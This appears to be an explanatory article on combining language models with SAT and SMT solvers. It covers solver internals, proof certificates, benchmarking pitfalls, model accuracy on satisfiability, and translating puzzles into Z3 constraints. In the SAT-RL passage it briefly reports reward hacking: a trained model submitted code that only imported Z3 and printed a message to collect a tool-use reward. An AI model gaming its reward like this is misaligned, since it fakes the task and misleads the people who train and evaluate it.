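# Combining large language models with SAT and SMT solvers for automated theorem proving

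## What do SAT and SMT solvers do, and what could a language model add?

SAT and SMT solvers are programs that search for values that make a logical formula true, or prove that none exist. A SAT solver works on formulas whose variables can only be true or false. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver works on formulas that can also include numbers, arrays, functions and other data. The best known SMT solvers are Z3, from Microsoft Research, and cvc5, from Stanford University and the University of Iowa. Engineers use both kinds of solver to verify chips and software, and mathematicians use them to settle questions that can be reduced to a very large search.

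A large language model, a neural network trained to continue text, has nearly the opposite strengths of a solver. It can translate a paragraph of English into a formula or suggest the one auxiliary fact that makes a proof short, but it can get either task wrong with no visible sign of error. Researchers have combined the two in many ways, using the model for guesses and the solver for rigorous reasoning. How useful the guesses are depends on what the solver already does well and where its search gets stuck.

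### Satisfiability and refutation

A formula is satisfiable if some assignment of values to its variables makes it true, and unsatisfiable otherwise. SAT solvers take formulas in conjunctive normal form, which joins clauses with "and". Each clause joins literals with "or", and a literal is a variable or its negation (a or ¬a). An assignment therefore satisfies the formula when every clause contains at least one true literal. Other formulas must be translated first. For example, "a implies b" becomes the clause (¬a ∨ b), and larger expressions get extra variables that stand for their parts. *Z3 Internals (Draft)*, by Bjørner, Eisenhofer and colleagues, describes how Z3 translates machine arithmetic by representing each fixed-width integer as a row of true/false variables, one per bit, and each addition as clauses over those bits. This works well for 32-bit instructions but less well for the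 256-bit words of smart contracts.

Solvers prove statements by refutation. Chvalovský (2025), in *Satisfiability Modulo Theories (SMT)*, explains that a statement follows from a set of premises exactly when the premises and the negation of the statement are unsatisfiable together. Suppose the premises are "a implies b" and "b implies c", and the goal is "a implies c". The negated goal is "a is true and c is false". The first premise then makes b true, and the second makes c true, which contradicts the negated goal. No assignment satisfies both the premises and the negated goal, so the goal follows from the premises. If the solver had found a satisfying assignment, it would have been a counterexample.

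A formula with n variables has 2ⁿ assignments to rule out, and every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. Solvers still handle many industrial formulas with millions of variables because they rarely have to check assignments one by one.

### A SAT search by hand

Most modern SAT solvers use conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL), which João Marques-Silva and Karem Sakallah introduced in the 1990s. A formula with three variables is enough to show it:

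(¬a ∨ b) ∧ (¬b ∨ c) ∧ (¬a ∨ ¬c) ∧ (a ∨ b) ∧ (a ∨ ¬c)

Nothing forces a value at the start, so the solver guesses that a is true. Only b can now make the clause (¬a ∨ b) true, so the solver must set b to true. This kind of forced step is called unit propagation. The clause (¬b ∨ c) then forces c to be true. Both literals in (¬a ∨ ¬c) are now false, which is a conflict.

Before undoing the guess, CDCL works out the reason for the conflict, a step that plain backtracking skips. It starts from the violated clause (¬a ∨ ¬c) and looks up the clause that forced c, (¬b ∨ c). Merging the two cancels c and leaves (¬a ∨ ¬b). Merging the result with (¬a ∨ b), the clause that forced b, cancels b and leaves the single literal ¬a. This learned clause follows from the formula whatever the solver guesses, so the solver adds it to the formula and goes back to the point before the guess.

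Now ¬a forces a to be false. Then (a ∨ b) forces b to be true, (¬b ∨ c) forces c to be true, and (a ∨ ¬c) has no true literal. This second conflict doesn't depend on a guess, so the formula is unsatisfiable, and the solver has ruled out all eight assignments with only one guess.

The gain is far bigger in a large problem. A learned clause may mention only five of a million variables, yet it excludes every assignment that repeats the same bad combination of values. The solver also jumps back past any recent guesses that played no part in the conflict.

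CDCL leaves several choices to heuristics. The branching heuristic picks the next variable to guess a value for. Many solvers use a variant of VSIDS (variable state independent decaying sum), which keeps a score for every variable, raises it when the variable takes part in a conflict and gradually reduces old scores. *Discovering heuristics in a complex SAT solver with large language models* (2025) also describes learning-rate branching, which favours the variables most likely to contribute to new learned clauses. The phase heuristic decides whether to try true or false first.

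The solver restarts from time to time. According to *Revisiting Restarts of CDCL* (2024), a restart cancels the current partial assignment but keeps the variable order, the phases and the learned clauses, and frequent restarts greatly improve performance. They help because an unlucky early guess can keep the solver searching for hours in a region that it would leave at once after a restart, which gives running times a long tail. Solvers also delete learned clauses that have been of little use, because memory use would otherwise grow too much (*G-RRM*, 2026).

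None of these choices can produce a wrong answer, so a language model can make them without anyone having to trust it. Every learned clause follows from the original formula, so adding or deleting one doesn't change the set of satisfying assignments, and a restart discards only guesses. The choices can greatly affect speed, though, and a formula that takes seconds under one policy may run past the time limit under another.

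### From SAT to SMT

An SMT solver combines the same search with theory solvers, specialised procedures that each handle one kind of data. The usual design is called DPLL(T), or CDCL(T) in more recent writing, where T stands for the theory. *SMT Solving Fundamentals* (Bjørner, 2025) gives an example with the constraints x ≥ 0, y = x + 1, and either y > 2 or y < 1. The solver replaces each comparison with a true/false variable, which gives p₁, p₂ and (p₃ ∨ p₄), and passes these to the SAT search. The search might make p₁, p₂ and p₄ true and p₃ false. The arithmetic solver then finds that x ≥ 0, y = x + 1 and y < 1 cannot all hold, and returns the clause (¬p₁ ∨ ¬p₂ ∨ ¬p₄). The search resumes with that clause added and makes p₃ true instead of p₄. The values x = 2 and y = 3 satisfy the constraints.

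A theory solver can also make deductions before the assignment is complete. Bjørner, Eisenhofer and colleagues give the example (x > 0 ∨ y > 0) ∧ x + y < 0. Once the search has guessed x > 0, the arithmetic solver deduces that y > 0 must be false and passes this back as a forced value, so the search avoids wrongly guessing that y > 0 is true.

Real formulas mix theories, so the theory solvers have to exchange what they find. *Combining Theory Solvers* (Bjørner, 2025) gives a short example with two constraints, b + 2 = c and f(read(write(a, b, 3), c − 2)) ≠ f(c − b + 1), where write(a, b, 3) is the array a with 3 stored at position b. Arithmetic shows that c − 2 = b and c − b + 1 = 3. The read therefore returns the 3 stored at b, and the second constraint becomes f(3) ≠ f(3), so the formula is unsatisfiable.

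Techniques that work well in a SAT solver may not in an SMT solver. Bjørner doubts that rapid restarts are a good idea in one, where theory solvers keep introducing new literals during the search and the truth values in the Boolean skeleton depend on one another (x ≤ 0 implies x ≤ 1).

Basic DPLL(T) also cannot infer literals that the formula does not already contain. *LLM2SMT* (Janota and Olšák, 2026) illustrates this with a family of benchmark problems called equational diamonds. Each problem contains a chain of variables x₁, …, xₙ₊₁. For every link, either xᵢ = zᵢ and zᵢ = xᵢ₊₁, or xᵢ = vᵢ and vᵢ = xᵢ₊₁. The formula also includes x₁ ≠ xₙ₊₁. Both options make xᵢ equal to xᵢ₊₁, so a reader sees the contradiction immediately. But the equation xᵢ = xᵢ₊₁ occurs nowhere in the formula, so the solver has to refute 2ⁿ combinations of options one at a time. It would finish at once if it were given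 the n missing equations as lemmas (auxiliary statements, proved first and then used to prove the goal).

### Quantifiers

The methods described so far apply to formulas about particular values, but statements in mathematics and program verification usually contain quantifiers, such as "for all x". According to Microsoft's guide to Z3, the solver is a decision procedure for the quantifier-free theories it covers, but not in general for formulas with quantifiers, because no decision procedure for first-order logic can exist. On formulas with quantifiers, a solver may return "unknown" or run until its time limit.

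The solver handles quantifiers mainly by instantiation. It replaces "for all x" with particular values of x and passes the resulting formulas to the quantifier-free engine. In pure first-order logic, every unsatisfiable formula has a finite set of instances that is unsatisfiable, so the hard part is finding that set among infinitely many candidates. If the formula also involves integer arithmetic, such a set may not exist.

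E-matching uses patterns to choose instances of quantified formulas. The solver gives each formula a pattern containing its variables, and instantiates the formula whenever a matching term appears in the search. Terms are matched modulo known equalities, hence the "E". *Quantified Satisfiability Modulo Theories* (Bjørner, 2025) gives an example with the quantified formula "for all x, f(g(x, c)) = a" and the known facts b = c, g(c, b) = c and f(b) ≠ a. The pattern is g(x, c), which matches g(c, b) with x = c because b and c are equal. The new instance f(g(c, c)) = a reduces through the known equalities to f(b) = a, a contradiction. In an example from Microsoft's guide, the pattern f(g(x)) never matches because no such term exists, while the looser pattern g(x) lets Z3 refute the same formula. A pattern can also match too often. If each instance of an axiom about subtype(x, y) creates a term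 subtype(array-of x, array-of y), that term triggers the axiom again, without end. Z3 has heuristics for breaking out of these matching loops.

In model-based quantifier instantiation (MBQI), the solver finds a candidate solution to the quantifier-free part of a formula, then looks for a value of x at which the candidate violates the quantified part. ("Model" here has its logical meaning, a structure that makes a formula true.) If there is no such value, the formula is satisfiable. Otherwise the solver picks a term that has that value, adds the corresponding instance and repeats. For example, take f(t) < 0 together with "for all x, f(x) ≥ 0", over the integers. A first candidate might set t = 0 and f(0) = −1, which violates the quantified part at x = 0. Both the term t and the constant 0 have that value. If the solver picks t, the instance f(t) ≥ 0 contradicts f(t) < 0, so the formula is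 unsatisfiable. If it picks 0, the instance f(0) ≥ 0 only moves the next candidate to t = 1. A solver that kept choosing constants would then try t = 2, t = 3 and so on, and never finish. For some restricted classes of formula, including one that can express that an array is sorted, MBQI always terminates with the right answer. Outside them it may not, and according to Microsoft's guide, Z3 will probably diverge on a satisfiable formula whose only solutions are infinite.

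### Certificates and proof assistants

Solvers are large programs with bugs, so the more carefully built ones output a certificate that a small independent program can check. For a satisfiable formula, the certificate is a satisfying assignment, and the checker evaluates the formula under it. The SAT Competition, an annual contest between solvers, requires this assignment as a list of literals that includes at least one from every clause.

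An unsatisfiable verdict needs a proof, and CDCL produces one with little extra work. As *DRAT Proofs of Unsatisfiability for SAT Modulo Monotonic Theories* (2024) explains, the proof is essentially a log of the learned clauses, ending in the empty clause, which no assignment can satisfy. To check a clause, the checker assumes it is false and applies unit propagation. If that reaches a conflict, the clause follows from the formula and the earlier clauses. The standard log format is DRAT. With a numbered 1, a DRAT proof for the worked example has two lines, `-1 0` for ¬a and `0` for the empty clause, where the zero marks the end of a clause. The checker assumes a, propagates b and then c, reaches the conflict and accepts ¬a. Once ¬a is added, propagation alone reaches a conflict, so the checker accepts the empty clause.

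*The DRAT format and DRAT-trim checker* (Heule, 2016) adds two refinements. First, the log may record the deletion of clauses, which speeds up the checking of later steps. Deletions need no check themselves, because removing a clause cannot make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. Second, the log may add clauses that do not follow from the formula, provided they pass a slightly more elaborate propagation test, which ensures that a satisfiable formula stays satisfiable. Some of the techniques in the fastest solvers need to add such clauses. According to the SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks* page, the main track of the 2026 contest requires certificates for both satisfiable and unsatisfiable results, and some of the accepted checkers have machine-checked proofs of correctness.

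Unlike a solver, a proof assistant such as Lean, Isabelle or Rocq (formerly Coq) relies on a person or program to write the proof, then checks every step against the rules of its logic. It can express almost any mathematical statement, including those far outside the reach of SMT solvers. Proof assistants can also check a solver's work, though the check does not always succeed. When Janota and Olšák had their SMT solver export its refutations to Lean, Lean certified 285 of 4,169 attempts. No exported proof was found to be wrong. The most common cause of failure was a Lean tactic that could not prove a step, followed by timeouts.

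### Where a language model can enter

A language model could make a guess at each stage of this process. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026) covers using models to rewrite solver heuristics and to translate informal requirements into solver input. Other researchers have used models at the remaining stages.

| Where the model enters | What it writes | What checks it | What a bad guess costs |
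|---|---|---|---|
| Formalisation | A formula for a problem stated in words | The solver's parser, which catches errors of form only | Possibly a correct answer to the wrong question |
| Search guidance | An order of variables, starting values, solver settings | The solver's own search | Time |
| Solver code | A new heuristic, or an entire solver | Tests, and certificates for its answers | Time, or a wrong answer where nobody checks certificates |
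| Instantiations | Terms to substitute for x | The solver, working on the resulting instances | Time |
| Lemmas and loop invariants | Statements on the way to the goal | The solver, which must prove each one | Time |
| Whole proofs | A script for a verifier or proof assistant | The verifier or proof assistant | Time |

A loop invariant is a statement that holds before a loop in a program and after every pass through it. A verifier needs one to reason about a loop that may run any number of times.

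Throughout the table, the model proposes and the solver checks. This works because certain guesses can't lead to a wrong answer. An instance of "for all x" follows from the quantified formula, so if the formula plus a few guessed instances is unsatisfiable, the formula alone is too. A guessed lemma is used only after the solver has proved it. Guessed assumptions need more care. If the model suggests looking only at cases where i ≠ j, a solution found there solves the original problem, but failing to find one doesn't rule out a solution where i = j.

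Formalisation stands apart, because no solver can tell whether a formula matches the English it came from.

Janota and Olšák had a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 write an entire SMT solver for equality with unspecified functions, with no code from a human. The first version did not handle "and" and "or". The agent then generated random formulas, compared its answers with those of an established solver and fixed the discrepancies. The finished program solved 7,468 benchmark problems within 180 seconds each, compared with 7,500 for Z3 and 7,494 for cvc5. The agent needed a person to point out that the equational diamonds were causing exponential running times, but it then devised a preprocessing step that computes which equalities follow from each option and adds those common to both. This step supplies the missing equations, and the program then solved the diamonds instantly.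 The agent also left out trivial simplifications, such as replacing t = t by true.

### What a fair comparison needs

A system that pairs a model with a solver will nearly always solve some problems that one of the two misses. Showing that the pairing itself helped is harder, and the first step is to choose a measure. The simplest is the number of problems solved within a time limit. Competitions also use PAR-2, which the SAT Competition defines as a solver's average running time when each unsolved problem counts as twice the time limit, so a lower score is better. With a limit of 1,200 seconds and ten problems, a solver that finishes eight in 100 seconds each scores 560, and one that finishes nine in 300 seconds each scores 510, so the second solver wins despite being slower.

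The solver-only baseline runs the same solver on the same machine under the same limit, without the model. Its settings deserve as much attention as the new system's. Lv, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable LLM-Guided Focal SMT Solving for Quantified Arrays*, ran cvc5 on 1,015 problems about arrays and solved between 58 and 321 of them, depending only on the options. A paper that reported only the weakest configuration could credit a model with gains that different options would have produced. To guard against rewarding small gains, SMT-COMP, the annual contest for SMT solvers, lets a solver built on another team's solver win a division only if it improves on the original's PAR-2 score by at least 10% (Winterer, Jonáš and Kolárik, 2026, *21st International Satisfiability Modulo Theories Competition (SMT-COMP 2026)*).

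The model-only baseline gives the same problems to the same language model without a solver. It matters most when the solver's task is easy once the problem has been translated, because a strong model may answer such questions correctly by reasoning in text. A solver that helped a weak model in 2023 may add little to a 2026 model, so the gain needs to be measured again on newer models. The model should be allowed as many attempts and as much output alone as in the combined system.

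A subtler control keeps the whole combined system and removes only the model's contribution. Besides querying the model, such a system usually simplifies the formula, calls the solver repeatedly on altered versions and divides the time among them. Running it with empty proposals shows what these steps achieve by themselves, and running it with random but well-formed proposals shows what any guess would achieve. In the experiments of Lv and colleagues, for example, Z3 alone solved 141 problems, the system with random proposals solved 436, and the system with the language model solved 701, so more than half of the improvement over plain Z3 did not require a language model.

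The time limit should include the model's response time. Solvers finish many problems in under a second, while a call to a model can take anywhere from seconds to minutes, so stopping the clock during the call gives the combined system extra computation that isn't counted. SMT-COMP allows 20 minutes per problem, and the main track of the SAT Competition allows 5,000 seconds. SMT-COMP also forbids solvers from communicating over a network, which excludes any system that calls a model on a remote server. If a model instead rewrites a solver once, before any problem arrives, the computation it uses is spread over all later runs, and the finished solver can compete under the same time limits as any other. The SAT Competition, however, puts AI-generated and AI-tuned solvers in separate sub-tracks and makes them ineligible for the regular prizes.

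A portfolio is a set of solvers or settings run on the same problem, which counts as solved if any one of them succeeds. Solvers are good at different problems, so adding almost any second method increases the number solved. A system that tries a language model's suggestions and then falls back on the ordinary solver is a portfolio of two, so it should be compared with a portfolio of conventional methods given the same total computing time. Researchers often report a "virtual best" result instead, which counts every problem that at least one of several solvers solved when each had the full time limit. This is a stricter test because those solvers together get more computing time than any single system.

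Public benchmarks are also a flawed test for language models, because the problems or their solutions may be in the training data. SMT-COMP scrambles its benchmark files slightly so that solvers cannot recognise them by their surface features. This practice predates language models, and light scrambling may not stop a model from recognising a well-known problem. Problems written after the model's training data ends give a cleaner test.

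## How well do language models decide satisfiability without a solver?

Formulas are the cleanest test of how well a model decides satisfiability on its own. The model has little or nothing to translate, so its score, checked against a solver's answers, depends on how well it searches and deduces in text. Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, do well on problems with a few dozen clauses. Their accuracy falls as the formulas grow, at sizes a solver can handle in a fraction of a second.

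### Puzzles built from formulas

*SATBench* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tests language models on random formulas that GPT-4o turned into stories. For each formula, GPT-4o invented a setting, such as three musicians choosing between jazz and rock, gave every variable a meaning ("Alice performs in jazz") and rewrote every clause as a condition. To catch mistakes, the researchers had a model translate each story back into a formula and threw out any puzzle whose satisfiability had changed. The 2,100 remaining puzzles average 36 variables, 21 clauses and 555 words. The models could not use tools, and random guessing would score 50%. The table gives accuracy in percent for four of the models, by number of clauses.

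| Model | Satisfiable, 4–19 | Satisfiable, 20–30 | Satisfiable, 31–50 | Unsatisfiable, 4–19 | Unsatisfiable, 20–30 | Unsatisfiable, 31–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86 | 82 | 81 | 54 | 27 | 19 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 88 | 78 | 83 | 94 | 63 | 42 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95 | 88 | 71 | 98 | 90 | 84 |
| o4-mini | 97 | 97 | 91 | 98 | 88 | 65 |

GPT-4o was correct on 81% of the longest satisfiable puzzles and 19% of the longest unsatisfiable ones. It answered "satisfiable" equally often on both, so its answers did not help tell the two apart. Most models did worse on unsatisfiable puzzles, but DeepSeek-R1 did worse on satisfiable ones among the longest puzzles. Part of the gap between a model's accuracy on satisfiable and unsatisfiable puzzles therefore comes from its preference for one answer.

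Scores have risen since. *SAT-RL* (Sun and Meel, 2026) reports scores of 93.0% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 92.0% for GPT-5.6 Luna on 525 of the SATBench puzzles, but only 56.0% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The paper studies tool use, so these figures are not reliable evidence of what the models can do in text alone.

A model that can run code can call a SAT solver, so it only has to write the formula. Sun and Meel trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, to use a solver this way. Untrained, it scored 14.1%, far below chance, mainly because it rarely put its answer in the required format. After training with solver calls it scored 97.2%, and 94.0% of its formulas were logically equivalent to the original, since a wrong formula can still give the right yes or no. A version trained with code execution but without being encouraged to use solvers reached 83.5%. When the researchers stopped rewarding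 correct formulas, accuracy fell to 91.2% and the model learned to submit code that only imported Z3 and printed a message, which earned the reward for using a solver.

### The hard region of random 3-SAT

Most SATBench puzzles have fewer clauses than variables. A contradiction needs more clauses than the variables it involves, so any contradiction in these puzzles must be confined to a small part of the story. Random 3-SAT is a more demanding test. Each clause contains three literals on randomly chosen variables, and the ratio of clauses to variables controls the difficulty.

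A clause on three different variables rules out one assignment in eight. A random formula with n variables and m such clauses therefore has 2ⁿ(7/8)ᵐ satisfying assignments on average. With 10 variables, that is about 71 assignments for 20 clauses, 3 for 43 clauses and 0.02 for 80 clauses. Large random formulas change abruptly from almost always satisfiable to almost never satisfiable near 4.27 clauses per variable.

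Solvers are slowest around that ratio. Well below it, there are many solutions and the solver soon finds one. Well above it, most guesses lead quickly to a conflict, so the refutation is short. Near the threshold there are few solutions or none, and conflicts appear only after many guesses. Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, showed that the median number of guesses the solver MiniSat made on formulas with 75 variables peaked near the threshold and dropped on both sides.

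*Can Large Language Models Reason?* (Hazra, Venturato and colleagues, 2024) was the first test of language models against this curve, and is now dated. It gave GPT-4 Turbo random formulas with at most 10 variables, written either as lists of clauses or as a menu problem in which each diner is content if one liked dish is ordered or one disliked dish is left out. The model had to produce a satisfying assignment or report that none existed. Its accuracy was high at low and high ratios and fell to about 10% in the hard region. When it only translated the menu problem into input for the solver MiniSat, the two together solved close to 100% of the problems at every ratio.

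*Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (2025), by the same group, repeated the test a year later with newer models. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3 also dropped to about 10%. DeepSeek R1 did better in the hard region than the others did in the easy ones. Its written reasoning resembled a solver's search, with unit propagation and backtracking, but it sometimes overlooked a clause, kept a value it had already undone, or gave up before exploring every branch.

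The dip resembles the difficulty solvers have in the same region, but it may have a simpler cause. Ten variables allow only 1,024 assignments, so none of these formulas is hard for a solver. At low ratios many assignments work, and at high ratios "none" is nearly always the right answer, so the easy answers fail only in the middle. The group's data fit this explanation. All the models except R1 did better on formulas with a larger share of satisfying assignments, both inside and outside the hard region.

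### Hard problems or long ones?

Larger formulas separate the two explanations better. Zhang and colleagues tested 12 models on 75-variable formulas at five ratios from 3.5 to 5.5, with 320 formulas at each. Most models answered "satisfiable" almost everywhere, so they were nearly always right at 3.5 and nearly always wrong from 5.0 upwards, where formulas get easier for a solver again. Only GPT-5's answers shifted steadily towards "unsatisfiable" as clauses were added, though more gradually than the true answers.

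The researchers then removed the benefit of always giving one answer by pairing unsatisfiable formulas, with 3.5 to 4 clauses per variable, with versions made satisfiable by a small edit, such as flipping one literal. A model got credit for a pair only if it classified both formulas correctly, so always answering "satisfiable" scores 0 and coin flipping scores 0.25. GPT-5 scored 0.79 at 25 variables, or roughly 90 to 100 clauses. At 50 variables it scored 0.35, but only about 20% of its runs finished in time. The score must leave out unfinished runs, since otherwise it could not exceed 0.2. Models without reasoning training typically scored below 0.2 at 25 variables. GPT-5 is no longer OpenAI's newest model, and later ones may stay accurate on larger formulas.

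Language models can fail on long formulas even when the logic is easy. In 2-SAT, where clauses have at most two literals, each clause (a ∨ b) means that ¬a implies b and ¬b implies a. The formula is unsatisfiable exactly when some variable implies its own negation and the negation implies the variable. A program can check this in time proportional to the formula's length. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues, 2026) tested models on unsatisfiable formulas built around one such loop of implications and worded as everyday problems about teams, guests or door locks. Qwen3-Next, the best of seven open models, got 100% right with 5 clauses, 97% with 20, 82% with 50 and 77% with 100. GPT-OSS fell from 92% to 40% over the same range. GPT-5 did much better in Zhang and colleagues' 2-SAT tests, where it performed well on formulas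 with up to 50 variables.

Verma (2026), in *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard*, instead varied the difficulty for solvers while holding the clause-to-variable ratio nearly fixed, using Tseitin formulas. These formulas describe a parity puzzle on a graph. Each edge is a variable, and each vertex requires either an odd or an even number of its edges to be true. Each true edge is counted at two vertices, so the counts over all vertices add up to an even number. The formula is therefore unsatisfiable if an odd number of vertices require an odd count.

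A person can write that argument in a few lines, but the clause-merging steps of CDCL cannot express it compactly. The shortest refutation built from these steps grows exponentially with the size of a well-connected graph but stays short for a ladder-shaped one. With about 60 variables, the solver Glucose needed a median of 5,550 conflicts for the well-connected graphs and 117 for the ladders.

| Model | Well-connected graph | Ladder | Random unsatisfiable, 6 clauses per variable |
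|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 18% | 38% | 27% |
| Llama 4 | 53% | 22% | 0% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 30% | 47% | 2% |

The models showed no matching pattern, and the average difference between the two graph types was 1.7 points. The random formulas in the last column were the easiest unsatisfiable ones for the solver, yet two of the three models got almost none right. These formulas had more than twice as many clauses as the graph formulas with the same number of variables, which fits the explanation based on length. However, an effect of difficulty would have been hard to detect, because Verma ran the models on formulas with 12 to 30 variables, where the solver's conflict counts differed only about 3.5-fold, and most of the accuracies were below chance.

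Jiang and Cai (2026), in *Beyond Clause Count*, found that Tseitin formulas with matched clause counts but different graphs could still differ substantially in difficulty for models. The way a problem is presented also affects accuracy. Verma tested Llama 3.3 on pigeonhole formulas, which claim that n + 1 pigeons can each have their own hole among n. The model was right on every original formula, but its accuracy fell to 6.7% when the variables were renamed and the clauses shuffled, although neither change affects satisfiability. GPT-5's paired score at 25 variables fell from 0.79 to about 0.27 when Zhang and colleagues restated the same formulas as the graph problem of choosing a limited number of vertices that touch every edge.

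Pan, Ganesh and colleagues (2025) showed in *Can Transformers Reason Logically?* that a transformer, the type of network behind language models, can in principle decide 3-SAT by writing out a search with backtracking. Transformers they trained on such searches did well on new formulas of the sizes seen in training but had limited success on longer ones.

### Checking the answer

A program can check a language model's satisfying assignment just as it checks a solver's, so a wrong assignment is easy to reject. When the model answers "unsatisfiable", it gives only a prose explanation, which no program can check in the same way, and even a careful explanation may leave out a case.

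Language models score considerably lower on satisfiable problems when their assignments are checked as well as their verdicts. In one family of satisfiable puzzles from Es-sebbani and colleagues, all seven models gave the correct verdict on every 10-clause puzzle, but the Llama model gave a valid assignment for only 1.7% of them, and the other models for 80% to 93%. At 15 clauses, the OLMo model still got every verdict right, but only 55% of its assignments were valid.

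Wei and colleagues found the same gap in SATBench. Claude 3.7 Sonnet classified 83% of the satisfiable puzzles correctly but gave a valid assignment for only 46%. For o4-mini the figures were 95% and 73%. On unsatisfiable puzzles, accuracy fell less once the explanation was also checked, from 66% to 61% for Claude and from 84% to 74% for o4-mini. The two checks differ in strength. For a satisfiable puzzle, GPT-4o extracted the assignment from the model's answer and tested it against each clause. For an unsatisfiable one, it checked whether the explanation matched a small contradictory set of clauses that a solver had found. People who reviewed a sample of 100 puzzles put GPT-4o's accuracy on these checks at 93%, which is adequate for a benchmark but too low for verifying proofs.

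### Time and cost

Verma recorded both the solver's conflicts and the number of tokens (word fragments) each model wrote, which allows the most direct comparison of effort. Nemotron 3 Ultra, the one reasoning model with enough usable answers, wrote a median of 8,385 tokens for the well-connected graphs and 9,998 for the ladders, whereas the solver needed more conflicts for the well-connected graphs. With a higher token limit and larger formulas, the model also wrote more for the well-connected graphs, but the difference could be due to chance. On the random unsatisfiable formulas, it reached its limit of 16,384 tokens on all 28 problems for which it gave an answer, and got 3.6% right. Glucose needed a median of 43.5 conflicts for such formulas even at 60 variables.

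At 100 tokens a second and ten dollars per million tokens, a 10,000-token answer takes 100 seconds and costs 10 cents. A CDCL solver typically works through thousands of conflicts a second on formulas this small, so even the hardest graphs, which require 5,550 conflicts, take about a second on an ordinary computer.

By contrast, Hazra and colleagues found that GPT-4 and DeepSeek R1 both wrote more in the hard region, though on much smaller formulas. Neither result shows that language models can match a solver's efficiency. At 50 variables, most of GPT-5's runs timed out, while MiniSat had labelled every formula in the test.

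## Does translating a problem into constraints beat letting the model reason?

Language models lose accuracy on long deductions, and solvers don't accept English as input, so the usual way to combine them is to have the model translate the problem into constraints and the solver find the answer. This helps only if the model makes fewer mistakes translating the problem than it would reasoning through it. In 2023 it usually helped. By 2026 the gain had shrunk or disappeared on the easier benchmarks, but it was still large on problems with long chains of deduction or very many possible arrangements.

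### One puzzle, from text to answer

Ana, Ben and Cy live in three houses in a row, numbered 1 to 3 from left to right. Ana lives somewhere to the left of Ben. Cy does not live next to Ana. Who lives in house 1?

To translate the puzzle, a model first chooses variables, here a house number for each person, and then writes a constraint for each sentence. A first attempt in Z3's Python interface might look like this:

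```
from z3 import *
ana, ben, cy = Ints("ana ben cy")
s = Solver()
for h in [ana, ben, cy]:
    s.add(1 <= h <= 3)
s.add(Distinct(ana, ben, cy))
s.add(ana < ben)
s.add(cy != ana + 1, cy != ana - 1)
print(s.check(), s.model())
```

The text doesn't state that the three live in different houses, so the model has to add that constraint with `Distinct`. The code also fails because Python must reduce the first comparison in `1 <= h <= 3` to true or false before evaluating the second, and `h` has no value yet. Z3 stops with the message "Symbolic expressions cannot be cast to concrete Boolean values". The pipeline sends the code and the message back to the model, which changes the line to `s.add(1 <= h, h <= 3)`. On the second run, Z3 finds the constraints satisfiable, with Ana in house 1, Ben in 2 and Cy in 3. A fixed rule or another call to the model then turns these values into the answer, Ana.

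SMT-LIB, the text format that most SMT solvers read, expresses the same constraints in another notation, such as `(declare-const ana Int)` and `(assert (< ana ben))`. It allows the chained comparison, written `(assert (<= 1 ana 3))`, so this bug would not arise.

Another assignment might put someone else in house 1. To rule that out, the pipeline can add the negated answer, `ana != 1`, and call the solver again, which finds the constraints unsatisfiable.

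*SatLM* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) lists three ways a translation can visibly fail: the solver reports an error or runs out of time, it finds no solution, or it finds several. If the model forgets the clue about Cy, the order Cy, Ana, Ben also fits, so the answer is ambiguous. If it writes `h < 3` instead of `h <= 3`, three people have to share two houses and no solution exists. In either case the system can ask for a correction or decline to answer. But if the model reverses the first clue and writes `ana > ben`, the solver finds exactly one solution, with Cy in house 1, and there is no sign of a mistake.

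### The gains of 2023

Ye and colleagues compared three ways of using Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code: reasoning step by step in text, writing an ordinary program that calculates the answer, and writing constraints for the Z3 solver. On arithmetic word problems that need a system of equations, Codex scored 46.5% with text, 43.4% with programs and 69.4% with constraints. On a general set of school arithmetic problems, programs did about as well as constraints (72.7% against 71.8%). Many of those problems already state what to calculate and in what order, so a program only has to follow the steps. A system of equations requires working out the order first, which the solver does.

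Translating logic problems into constraints also worked better than letting the model reason. It raised Codex's accuracy from 80.1% to 99.7% on ProofWriter, a synthetic set of facts and if-then rules, and from 23.5% to 35.0% on analytical questions from the US law school admission test.

Pan, Albalak and colleagues (2023), in *Logic-LM*, gave each type of problem its own solver. They used Z3 for the law school questions, Pyke, a rule engine, for facts and if-then rules, and Prover9 for first-order logic, which has "for all" and "there exists". Prover9 is a theorem prover that also works by refutation. When a translation did not run, Logic-LM used the model's step-by-step answer instead. Over five benchmarks it beat step-by-step reasoning by an average of 9 points with GPT-3.5 and 5 points with GPT-4. (The paper's figures of 18.4% and 10.4% are relative gains.)

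Translation made GPT-4 less accurate on one benchmark, PrOntoQA, which requires five simple deductions in a row about fictional characters. GPT-4 scored 98.8% when it reasoned step by step and 83.2% when it translated the problems with Logic-LM.

*LINC* (Olausson, Gu and colleagues, 2023) had the model translate each problem ten times, ran Prover9 on every version and took the majority answer. The baselines also got ten attempts. One benchmark, FOLIO, consists of short arguments written by experts, whose conclusions are true, false or uncertain given the premises. On FOLIO, LINC raised accuracy from 41.8% to 56.0% for the small open model StarCoder+ and from 54.9% to 62.6% for GPT-3.5. GPT-4 scored 72.5% with LINC and 75.3% when reasoning step by step, a difference that could be due to chance. On ProofWriter, GPT-4 reached 98.3% with LINC, 26 points above its step-by-step score.

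Olausson and colleagues also ran a control in which the model wrote the formulas and then answered without the prover. This did no better than having the model answer immediately, so the gain came from the prover and not from writing formulas.

Translation and step-by-step reasoning mostly failed on different problems. With GPT-4 on FOLIO, at least one method was wrong on 74 of the 182 problems, but both were wrong on only 21, and 16 of those were ambiguous or faulty. When LINC, the translation method, answered "true" or "false", it was right 93% of the time, compared with 81% for step-by-step reasoning, but it found only 60% of the true and false cases, compared with 75%. If a translation loses a premise, the prover usually finds no proof and the answer is "uncertain". A system that used the prover's proofs where they existed and the model's judgement elsewhere could therefore beat both.

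### Why some translations never run

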